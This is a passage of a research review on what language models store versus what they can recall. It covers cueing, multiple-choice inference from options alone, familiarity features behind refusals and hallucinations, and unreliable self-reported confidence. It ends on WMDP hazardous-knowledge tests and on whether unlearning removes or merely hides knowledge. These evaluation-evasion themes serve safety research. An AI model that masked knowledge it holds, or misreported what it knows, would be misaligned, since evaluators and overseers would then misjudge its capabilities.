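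### Locked inside, or short of a cue?

The two Google studies reach different conclusions, although they share three authors. *Inside-Out* treats answers that never appear in 1,000 samples as a limit on what models can generate, and suggests new ways of choosing tokens that would use a model's internal signals. One possible cause, according to the paper, is that post-training concentrates probability on a single answer. Calderon and colleagues suspect that a model may often be able to state knowledge that seems hidden if the prompt resembles the text in which the model learned it.

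Neither study rules out the other's explanation. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used one wording of each question, so their 1,000 samples were all tries with the same cue. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, a right answer that never appears is inaccessible with that cue, but a different cue might elicit it. WikiProfile varies the cue but counts a fact as encoded only if the model can state it in at least one context, so it cannot detect an encoded fact that the model cannot state in any context.

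The experiments on thinking favour the second explanation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues took some of their questions from the same collection as *Inside-Out* and tested one of the same models, Qwen3-32B. Thinking changes the context in which the model answers, and it produced correct answers that repeated sampling without thinking had missed. But nobody has shown that these answers were to the questions on which a probe had succeeded. A direct test would give the model a passage like those in WikiProfile for each answer that only the probe could find.

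If recall depends on the right context, that context may still be hard to supply. The WikiProfile passages come from the encyclopaedia article that states the fact, and they stop just before the answer. A person who can write such a passage already knows a lot about the subject.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

Most of this evidence concerns well-documented public facts. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile are about subjects with their own Wikipedia article, and developers probably prioritize Wikipedia when choosing training data. The *Inside-Out* questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The invented facts are closer to thinly covered material, but they were added after the main training, in short, clear sentences that worded each fact in ten ways.

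Technical details that appear once or twice in specialist papers may differ. The result for Gemma 3 27B suggests that, as facts become rarer relative to what a model can hold, more of them will be missing from the model altogether, and neither thinking nor a better cue can retrieve a missing fact. Rare technical facts might also fall in the middle range that Davidson and colleagues found, where a model can judge an answer but not produce it. Calderon and colleagues designed their method so that others can apply it to specialist documents, but their results cover only Wikipedia.

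Almost all the questions also ask for a single item, such as a name, a place or a number. Technical knowledge often consists of many facts that depend on one another, and a model that can recall each fact separately may still be unable to combine them.

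## Does picking the right answer show memory or inference?

A model can pass a multiple-choice test without having stored the answers. It can solve 7x + 12 = 61 by trying each of the four values offered for x. On a factual question, it can reject three options it knows to be wrong, or choose the one that fits best. A correct choice may reflect memory of the answer, memory of something else, or no memory at all. The same uncertainty applies to the WikiProfile recognition results.

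Two kinds of experiments help distinguish memory from inference. In one, researchers hide the question to see how well a model can answer from the options alone. In the other, they hide the options and give the model a small cue instead.

### Answering without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among the options of standard tests without seeing the questions. On items it had not trained on, it got 39 percent right on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and has four options per question, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. Guessing would give 25 and 10 percent. It got 83 percent on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 93 percent on GoldenSwag, whose makers had selected its questions to reduce problems of this kind.

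These scores measure how easily a fine-tuned model can tell right options from wrong ones, but they don't show that models usually answer this way. Without fine-tuning, the same model got 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use clues in the options.

Stronger models do well without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Written reasoning from three of the models suggests that they often inferred the missing question. When they did this and chose the right answer, the inferred question matched the real one 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when they chose wrongly. Written reasoning is only a rough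 guide to how a model reached its answer, although this reasoning passed the paper's three checks.

Some successes were much less impressive. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

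A model that hasn't seen the question can also use its knowledge of the subject to choose an answer. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options translate as "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the civil code, so a model that knows the code has a reason to prefer it. Choosing it for that reason would show memory of the law, but not that the model could answer the question.

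The question bank has been public since 2024, so models may also have been trained on it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6 percent of cases. When shown only the options, it scored 49.3 percent on a filtered set of these questions, but it did no better on the questions whose hidden option it had nearly reproduced than on the others, so memory of the exam probably does not explain its score.

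### Do better wrong options help?

The obvious remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, dropping every question it got right in at least five of eight attempts. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4 percent, slightly below chance. Most of the other models did little better than their bias towards certain positions (such as always answering A) would predict, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 percent. Filtering with one model may therefore leave questions that a stronger model can still answer from the options alone.

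Shown only the options for a sample of about 200 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.6 percent. Replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions lowered its score to 16.8 percent. This overcorrected, because a test-taker could then gain by avoiding whatever looked right to it. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 scored only 22.8 percent without the question. The options there are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, so they are meaningless without it.

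Having a model write additional wrong options creates other problems. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that the model-written options in MMLU-Pro lower scores, but that some are implausible and others are also correct answers.

The best evidence that good distractors help comes from Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They took several questions on the same text or topic, put all the options in one list, and asked the model to match each question with its answer. A model can no longer succeed by rejecting three weak options, because the list includes plausible answers to the other questions.

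Weak models lost far more accuracy than strong ones. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.6 to 25.0 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8 to 88.6 percent. The length of the list did not cause the drop. On QuALITY, a reading test, Eltahir and colleagues also tried lists of the same length in which the wrong options were answers to unrelated questions, and every model did at least as well as in the original format.

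Strong models can often find the right option without the question, but they seem to have little need to do so when they can see the question. Testing a model with a long list of options cannot separate memory from inference, because the model could find the answer either by remembering it or by working it out from the question. In QuALITY, for example, the answer comes from a passage that the model has just read.

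Multiple-choice scores also depend on whether a model reasons before or after seeing the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 sets of questions. Multiple-choice scores predicted open-answer performance well when the models reasoned before seeing the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view tended to score well above their open-answer level, and harder options did not reliably prevent this.

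Leaving out the options removes the problem. Chandak and colleagues let models answer freely and had a second model check each answer against the correct one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores dropped by over 20 percent. They had to exclude more than half of the questions they started with, because a question had to make sense without options and have a single right answer. However, a model that fails an open question may still have the answer stored.

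### Words that models recognise but don't produce

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recognition and production on the same words, then checked whether a cue would elicit the words the models had failed to produce. They used 1,503 English and 903 Chinese dictionary definitions, reworded so that a model could not simply complete a familiar dictionary entry. The six open models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters.

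Each model had 21 attempts to name the word, one with greedy decoding and 20 by sampling. An item counted as a failure if no attempt produced the word or an accepted synonym. Models failed on 15 to 29 percent of the English items and 57 to 72 percent of the Chinese ones, which were harder.

In a separate test, the model had to pick the word from four options, shown in four different orders. The researchers counted a word as recognised if the model chose it in at least three orders, and as unrecognised if the model chose it in one or none. Among the failures that fell into either group, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

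For example, Qwen2.5-72B was asked 21 times to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without seeking input from others. It answered "isolationism" every time, but it chose the right word, "unilateralism", in all four versions of the multiple-choice test.

Xia and colleagues tested how far a model could get by judging which word fits. They replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word close to the definition but wrong. Four of the models consistently chose the decoy in 28 to 41 percent of cases. Some of this would happen by chance, since a model that stuck to one arbitrary word in all four orders of the options would choose the decoy about a quarter of the time.

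When the right word was back among the options, the models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Memory of that particular word could explain at most this difference. It may explain less, because the right word also fits the definition better than the decoy, so a model judging only by fit would choose it more often too.

Xia and colleagues then made the recognition test stricter. In one version, all three wrong options were words whose definitions overlapped strongly with the definition shown. In another, the model also had to define the word correctly when shown it. The table gives the ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures. All six models wrote definitions, but the researchers had only four models' definitions checked, so the table also gives the original ratio for those four.

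| Test | Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 6 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| Harder options | 6 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Original options | 4 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| Harder options and a correct definition | 4 | 3.90 | 1.66 |
| The same, with every other failure counted as unrecognised | 4 | 1.70 | 0.65 |

The ratio depends on the test. Under the strictest count, the models still recognised about 39 percent of the Chinese words they failed to produce and 63 percent of the English ones. One of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, also failed the definition test on 22 percent of the Chinese words it could produce, so the test was probably too strict for that model in Chinese.

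Harder options don't rule out inference either, because the right word still fits best. They show only that the models didn't rely on the wrong options being easy to reject.

### What a first letter brings out

Xia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a test with no answer options, similar in principle to Tulving and Pearlstone's use of category names. For each word that a model had failed to produce, they gave the model the definition again, along with the word's first letter (or first character in Chinese), and took 20 more samples.

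The models would have produced some words on a second try even without a cue, so the researchers compared the cue with 20 more samples taken without it. They also tried a wrong first letter. The table shows the share of initially missed words that the models then produced.

| Second attempt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
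| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue helped every model in both languages. Qwen2.5-72B produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples when given the letter u, and in none without it. Asking models to think step by step, with no letter, also helped. With five samples for each method, it recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than trying again did, but only 6 points more of the Chinese words.

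When a definition fits several words, the letter might just tell the model which one the researchers want. Three annotators checked the English items by hand and judged, by majority vote, that 330 of the 640 definitions fitted only one word. On these, the letter added 50.5 points, almost exactly the same as on the whole set.

With the cue, the models also produced many words that they had failed to recognise. In English, they produced 49 percent of the unrecognised words and 63 percent of the recognised ones. In Chinese, the figures were 25 and 36 percent. Failing the multiple-choice test was therefore weak evidence that a word was missing from the model.

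### Retrieval or search?

The first letter may help the model retrieve a word it had almost recalled from the definition, or it may let the model search the words it knows for one that begins with that letter and fits the definition. The model must have stored the word in either case, but in a search it works out during the test that this word is the answer.

The first explanation requires very little. Suppose a model gives "isolationism" a probability of 98 percent, "unilateralism" 0.5 percent, and all other words beginning with u a combined 0.1 percent. Twenty samples would miss "unilateralism" about nine times out of ten. If the letter only rules out words that don't begin with u, the probability of "unilateralism" rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent. The definition had already pointed to the word, but "isolationism" ranked far above it. Xia and colleagues count such a word as available, in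 Tulving and Pearlstone's sense.

One experiment was meant to separate the two explanations by changing what the letter pointed to. When the letter was the first letter of an invented word, the four models tested produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. The models were therefore not building new words to fit the cue. But the prompt asked for a real word, so a search through known words would give the same result.

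When the letter pointed to a decoy, the models produced the decoy in 14 to 21 percent of the English cases and 11 to 29 percent of the Chinese ones. They produced the right word about twice as often or slightly more when both were scored against a single accepted answer. Since the decoys usually fitted the definitions less well, we would expect this difference whether the models were remembering or inferring.

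Comparing the right word only with decoys that fitted about as well is more informative. In English, the models produced the right word in 61.8 percent of cases and the decoy in 32.9 percent. If they had searched by fit alone, the two rates should have been similar. But the comparison covers only 44 items, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 percentage points. The models might also have favoured the right word because it is more common or appeared more often near similar definitions in the training data. In Chinese, the rates were almost the same (32.0 and 30.8 percent).

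The experiment therefore shows that models often fail to produce stored words that a small cue can bring out. It does not show whether the models retrieve these words or find them by search.

This evidence also does not show that models resemble people in this respect, because no human group took the same tests. The closest human figure Xia and colleagues found is from a study of general knowledge, in which people who could not recall an answer picked it from four options 33.7 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. The models recognised 88.7 percent of the English words they had failed to produce and 78.4 percent of the Chinese ones. Models seem to recognise much more of what they cannot recall than people do, but the difference may come from the questions.

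### When the answer is not a single word's form

The result for words does not carry over to every kind of answer. Xia and colleagues gave four of the models 300 other items: 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 multiplications of two-digit numbers. The four models had 303 failures in total in which they still recognised the right answer. Giving them the correct first character recovered the answer in only 6 of these cases (2 percent), and giving them a wrong one did so in 4. For English words that models recognised, the correct first character recovered 63 percent and a wrong one recovered 5 percent.

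Many of the 303 were probably multiplications, which the multiple-choice test counted as recognised even though the model need not have stored the answers. A model can often pick out the right product from four options by estimating its size or checking its last digit. Giving the model the first digit as a cue does little to help it calculate the product. These results are therefore a clear case of inference being counted as recognition, but they provide little evidence about whether a cue would help a model recall a forgotten capital.

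Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 30 of the answers it had failed to produce and did not recognise 67, so the format alone does not guarantee a high ratio.

### What the models reported

Xia and colleagues also tested whether models could report which of the missing words they knew. After rejecting a model's wrong answer, they let it name the word, reply "TOT" for a tip-of-the-tongue state, or "DK" if it did not know the word. The models were about as likely to reply "TOT" for words they had failed to recognise as for words they had recognised (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no difference; uncertainty range 0.75 to 1.50).

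How often a model gave this reply depended mostly on its family. In a wider comparison of 14 models, each asked about all 1,503 English definitions in a new conversation, Gemma 3 27B replied "TOT" 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. The number of words a model recognised but could not produce varied much less, from 132 to 521.

Signals that the researchers calculated from the models separated failures from successes better than the models' own ratings did. The variation among a model's 20 sampled answers had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.81. When the models rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recognise the word, the AUC was at best 0.50 to 0.59.

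But the calculated signals may largely reflect how hard a word is for any model. The other five models' average failure rate on the same word predicted failure even better than these signals did, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. None of the signals reliably separated the words a model would recognise from those it would not.

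## Does a model carry a familiarity signal, and can it report it?

Language models carry a signal of whether a name is familiar, and researchers can read it before the model starts its answer. A name can be familiar even if the model can state almost nothing true about whoever or whatever it names. A model's answer when asked whether it knows something is a less reliable guide. Xia and colleagues found, for example, that models' self-reports do not separate the missing words they would recognise from those they would not.

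### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a familiarity signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to.

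The researchers asked models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by its activity on the last token of the name:

separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

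Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, across all four categories. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations while it runs. When they added the unknown-name feature, the chat version of the smaller model declined almost every question about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could lead the model to invent answers. For example, the model normally declined a question about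 Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when the feature was added.

The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also strong, since the added feature was about twice as large as the activations.

The researchers found the features in the base model, which had no chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusals to a familiarity signal that already existed. The signal also affects recall. When a model answers a question about a known name, some of its components carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name feature made these components draw less on the name, even when the model knew it.

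### How a familiar name leads to a made-up answer

The same kind of signal exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where it works by switching off a default refusal. When asked in one word which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Three groups of features contributed to this answer:

1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
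2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These too seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

With Michael Jordan, the first and third steps are the same. But his name also activates features specific to him, and these activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers "Basketball".

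Interventions support most of this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced answers such as "Underspecified". However, the account is probably incomplete, because strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

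The mechanism can fail when a familiar name suppresses the refusal even though the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline instead. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher. In Mandler's terms, Karpathy's name produced familiarity without recollection, and the model supplied a plausible title.

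### Familiarity without the facts

A single wrong paper title could be an accident, so it can't settle whether familiarity can exist without facts. Ferrando and colleagues could not settle this either, because they counted a name as known only if the model got facts about it right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, instead chose names by fame and measured familiarity and accuracy separately.

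The study tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model family, with questions about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. A probe that read the activations before the answer began separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly in every version, with an AUC of at least 0.99. A simpler measure of the activations also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUC of at least 0.97, which suggests that the signal doesn't just reflect invented names looking odd.

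Accuracy was far lower and depended on size. The table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each version described correctly.

| Parameters | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Strict grading required five correct answers out of five and sometimes penalised an answer just for being cut off. Even with lenient grading, the smallest version failed on most of the athletes whose names its activations marked as familiar. In 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the four versions declined only twice and hedged only once.

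A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), extended the work to twelve models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes separated real from invented Polish names in all four model families. In the models adapted to Polish, the signal was also stronger for names whose Wikipedia pages had more views. Two of these were general models that had been trained further on Polish text, which raised the signal's correlation with page views from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence that the signal depends on a model's training data.

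Of the twelve models, only Gemma 4 12B regularly declined to answer. Steering it one way along a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate for well-known names from 24 to 100 percent, and steering it the opposite way lowered its refusal rate for unknown names from 73 percent to zero. The effect that Ferrando and colleagues found therefore also occurs in a newer and somewhat larger model. The other models also carried a familiarity signal but generally answered anyway, so whether a model responds to an unfamiliar name with "I don't know" depends on its training.

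### Does the signal track truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's activations mainly show whether it is drawing on stored associations, rather than whether its answer is true. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination, or made-up answer. In an associated hallucination, the model relies on something it learned about the subject but gets the answer wrong. For example, it might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In an unassociated hallucination, the model has no such basis for its answer. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland.

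To tell associated hallucinations from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

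They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives the AUCs.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
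| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All four signals detected unassociated hallucinations well. For associated ones, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity were no better than guessing, and the activations were only moderately useful.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues classed a hallucination as associated if it depended on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do, so the two should look alike inside the model. But they also disturbed parts of the computation they had not used for sorting, and again found that associated hallucinations resembled correct answers.

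Associated hallucinations were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14 percent of answers about the most popular group and 1 percent about the least popular. A familiarity signal is therefore least useful for detecting errors on the subjects that people probably ask about most.

Activations contain some information about correctness. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in a small chat model, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. But such results can arise simply because some questions are harder for any model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording, length and subject. On 784 questions, the probe's predictions of whether Qwen3-1.7B would be right were only 2.4 percentage points better than those of the best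 classifier, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, the probe's advantage was 21 to 25 points. Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it confidently got wrong, which might explain the difference, but three models are too few to tell.

These findings seem to conflict with *Inside-Out*, where a probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on a model's outputs. The difference may be that *Inside-Out* compared several answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model's reasoning both across questions and within the same question. Activations added little across questions once the prediction accounted for difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

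### Asking the model what it knows

Researchers ask models about their own knowledge in several ways. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares three of them:

- Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that the model writes after answering.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked in a fresh conversation whether its answer is correct.
- P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked, before any attempt, whether it knows the answer.

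P(IK) is the closest measure to the feeling of knowing in Hart's experiments, although his participants made their judgments after failing to recall the answer. Both P(True) and P(IK) need to be recalibrated on questions with known answers before they can be read as the chance of being correct.

The familiarity features have little effect on how the model answers direct questions of this kind. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name, allowing only yes or no as an answer. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with these features moved the answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names, although similar steering had changed refusals drastically.

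Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured such judgements before and after teaching models new facts. Their score was

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

for a question such as "Can you answer this question correctly?" The AUCs in the table show how well J separated the questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | AUC before | AUC after new facts | AUC after training on judgements too |
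|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39%, 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53%, 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66%, 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68%, 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Larger Qwen models' judgements about themselves were generally more accurate, and the smallest model's were close to guessing. Learning new facts made the judgements worse in six of the seven models tested. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on trivia until it answered 87 percent of the training questions correctly. The AUC of its judgements on those questions fell from 0.70 to 0.46, so they no longer usefully indicated which answers it had learned.

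Even a high AUC does not show that a model consults its own memory. The model might judge that it can answer a question because the question looks easy. *Don't Ask* (2026) notes that classifiers that see only the input can match several results that researchers had attributed to introspection.

When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is often less reliable than confidence measured from its token probabilities or activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their next-token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a forecasting model's activations gave well-calibrated confidence, while the probabilities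 the model wrote were overconfident. The paper attributes the problem more to self-report than to self-knowledge.

An auditor may not always need access to activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to signals from a model's outputs raised the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.06. In these studies, the larger gain came from using the model's measured probabilities instead of its written statements of confidence.

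Letting a model reason first does not reliably make its self-assessment more accurate. When Fu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B more and more of its own solution to a mathematics problem, its yes-or-no judgements became more certain, but they did not test in that experiment whether the judgements became more accurate. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that long reasoning can make self-assessment less accurate even while it improves the answers.

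### When "I don't know" is evidence of ignorance

An auditor who gets the reply "I don't know" can treat it like a result from a membership test. Its weight depends on a ratio:

weight = (how often the model declines when it lacks the answer) / (how often it declines when it could give the answer)

Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations and 29.5 percent of those it had previously answered correctly, a ratio of 2.8. If the two kinds of question were equally common, a refusal would raise the probability that the model lacked the answer from 50 to about 74 percent, which is useful but far from conclusive. The model declined 28 percent of questions that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same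 rate as for questions it had answered correctly, so a refusal doesn't help tell those two kinds apart.

The wording of a question can also trigger a refusal. In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events named a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. When Kazei steered the model away from refusing, most refusals turned into wrong answers, so it had usually been right to decline. But judging by refusals alone would badly underestimate how much the model didn't know about the past.

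Steering in the other direction mostly changed how answers began. Forcing the model to start with a typical refusal phrase, without changing its activations, produced a complete refusal about a third of the time, as often as steering did. A reply that opens like a refusal may therefore reflect a habit of phrasing more than a lack of knowledge.

A model's "I don't know" is reasonable evidence that it cannot recall an answer if, on comparable questions with known answers, the same version mostly declines the ones it would get wrong and rarely declines those it would get right. Fu and colleagues' results show that a check made before further training may no longer hold afterwards. A check on one subject may also not hold for another, particularly if developers have trained the model to decline questions about one of them. A refusal on safety grounds does not show the same thing, because the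 model may decline whether or not it has the answer.

Even a reliable "I don't know" shows only that the model cannot recall the answer from the cue it was given. When Xia and colleagues rejected Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answer, "isolationism", the model replied that it did not know the word they wanted. Yet it could recognise the right word, "unilateralism", and produce it when given the first letter. Before concluding that a model has not stored something, an auditor also needs to see it fail recognition tests and recall tests with better cues, and even then some doubt remains.

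## What do tests of hazardous knowledge show about what a model holds?

A widely used public test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), tests recognition. A low score doesn't show whether a model never learned the material or later training suppressed it. Tests in other formats help distinguish these cases, as does measuring how quickly the model relearns the material. The results suggest that filtering the training data keeps much of the knowledge out of a model, whereas unlearning often leaves it in place.

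### What a WMDP score measures

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public test that would not spread dangerous information, so they tested proxy knowledge, which is close to hazardous knowledge but which experts judged safe to publish. It may be a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, a related topic or one component of it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

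The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions with four options each. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), about 1,270 are on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

In the standard procedure, the model receives a question with four options, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as its answer, and random guessing scores about 25 percent. The score measures recognition, because the model never has to put an answer into words. Refusals don't affect the score, because a model that would normally decline the question still gives one letter a higher probability than the rest.

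Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know many separate facts and be unable to combine them. Low scores also call for caution, because a model can fail when unlearning has hidden what it knows.

To check whether the proxy works, they used 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of knowledge go together, but it covers only one subject and two models. Both sets of questions were also multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show whether the models could recall either kind.

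One version of the paper also introduces an unlearning method, CUT, which changes the activations that hazardous text produces. The published version describes a related method, RMU. CUT lowered Zephyr 7B's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. But it did much worse on two MMLU subjects, virology and computer security, so CUT had also damaged related harmless knowledge.

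Li and colleagues then trained probes on the activations of the unlearned models. The probes picked the right option only slightly more often than chance, and the researchers concluded that CUT does more than hide knowledge superficially. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe reads only the model's activations. If unlearning disrupts the computation early on, the weights may still store knowledge that never reaches the activations being probed.

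### Questions that the supplied text does not answer

Unlearning methods need examples of what to remove, so Li and colleagues supplied collections of biology papers and cybersecurity documents. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked whether the test questions cover what these texts contain and found that many of the cybersecurity questions seem to depend on other knowledge.

Hu and colleagues took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer and searched for them in the matching collection. They found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity ones. A match can be a coincidence, since a word may appear in an unrelated sense. When they read the first five cybersecurity matches, only one involved any real overlap in knowledge. From this they estimated that the supplied text teaches the answers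 to roughly 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

Five questions are too few for such a precise estimate. If one of five randomly sampled matches is genuine, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The word search is also crude, because an answer made of numbers or short words may contain nothing to search for. And Hu and colleagues had a reason to look for problems with the benchmark, since their unlearning method lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points.

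Their general conclusion is still plausible. Some of the questions require a model to work out what a piece of code does, which it could not do from memorised text alone. If unlearning lowers the score on such questions, it has done more than remove memorised text. Hu and colleagues suggest that RMU's much larger reductions come from disrupting a model's reasoning about the whole subject. Such disruption might still reduce the risk of misuse, but a low score would then be poor evidence that the model lacks any particular fact.

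### Models that did not train on the material

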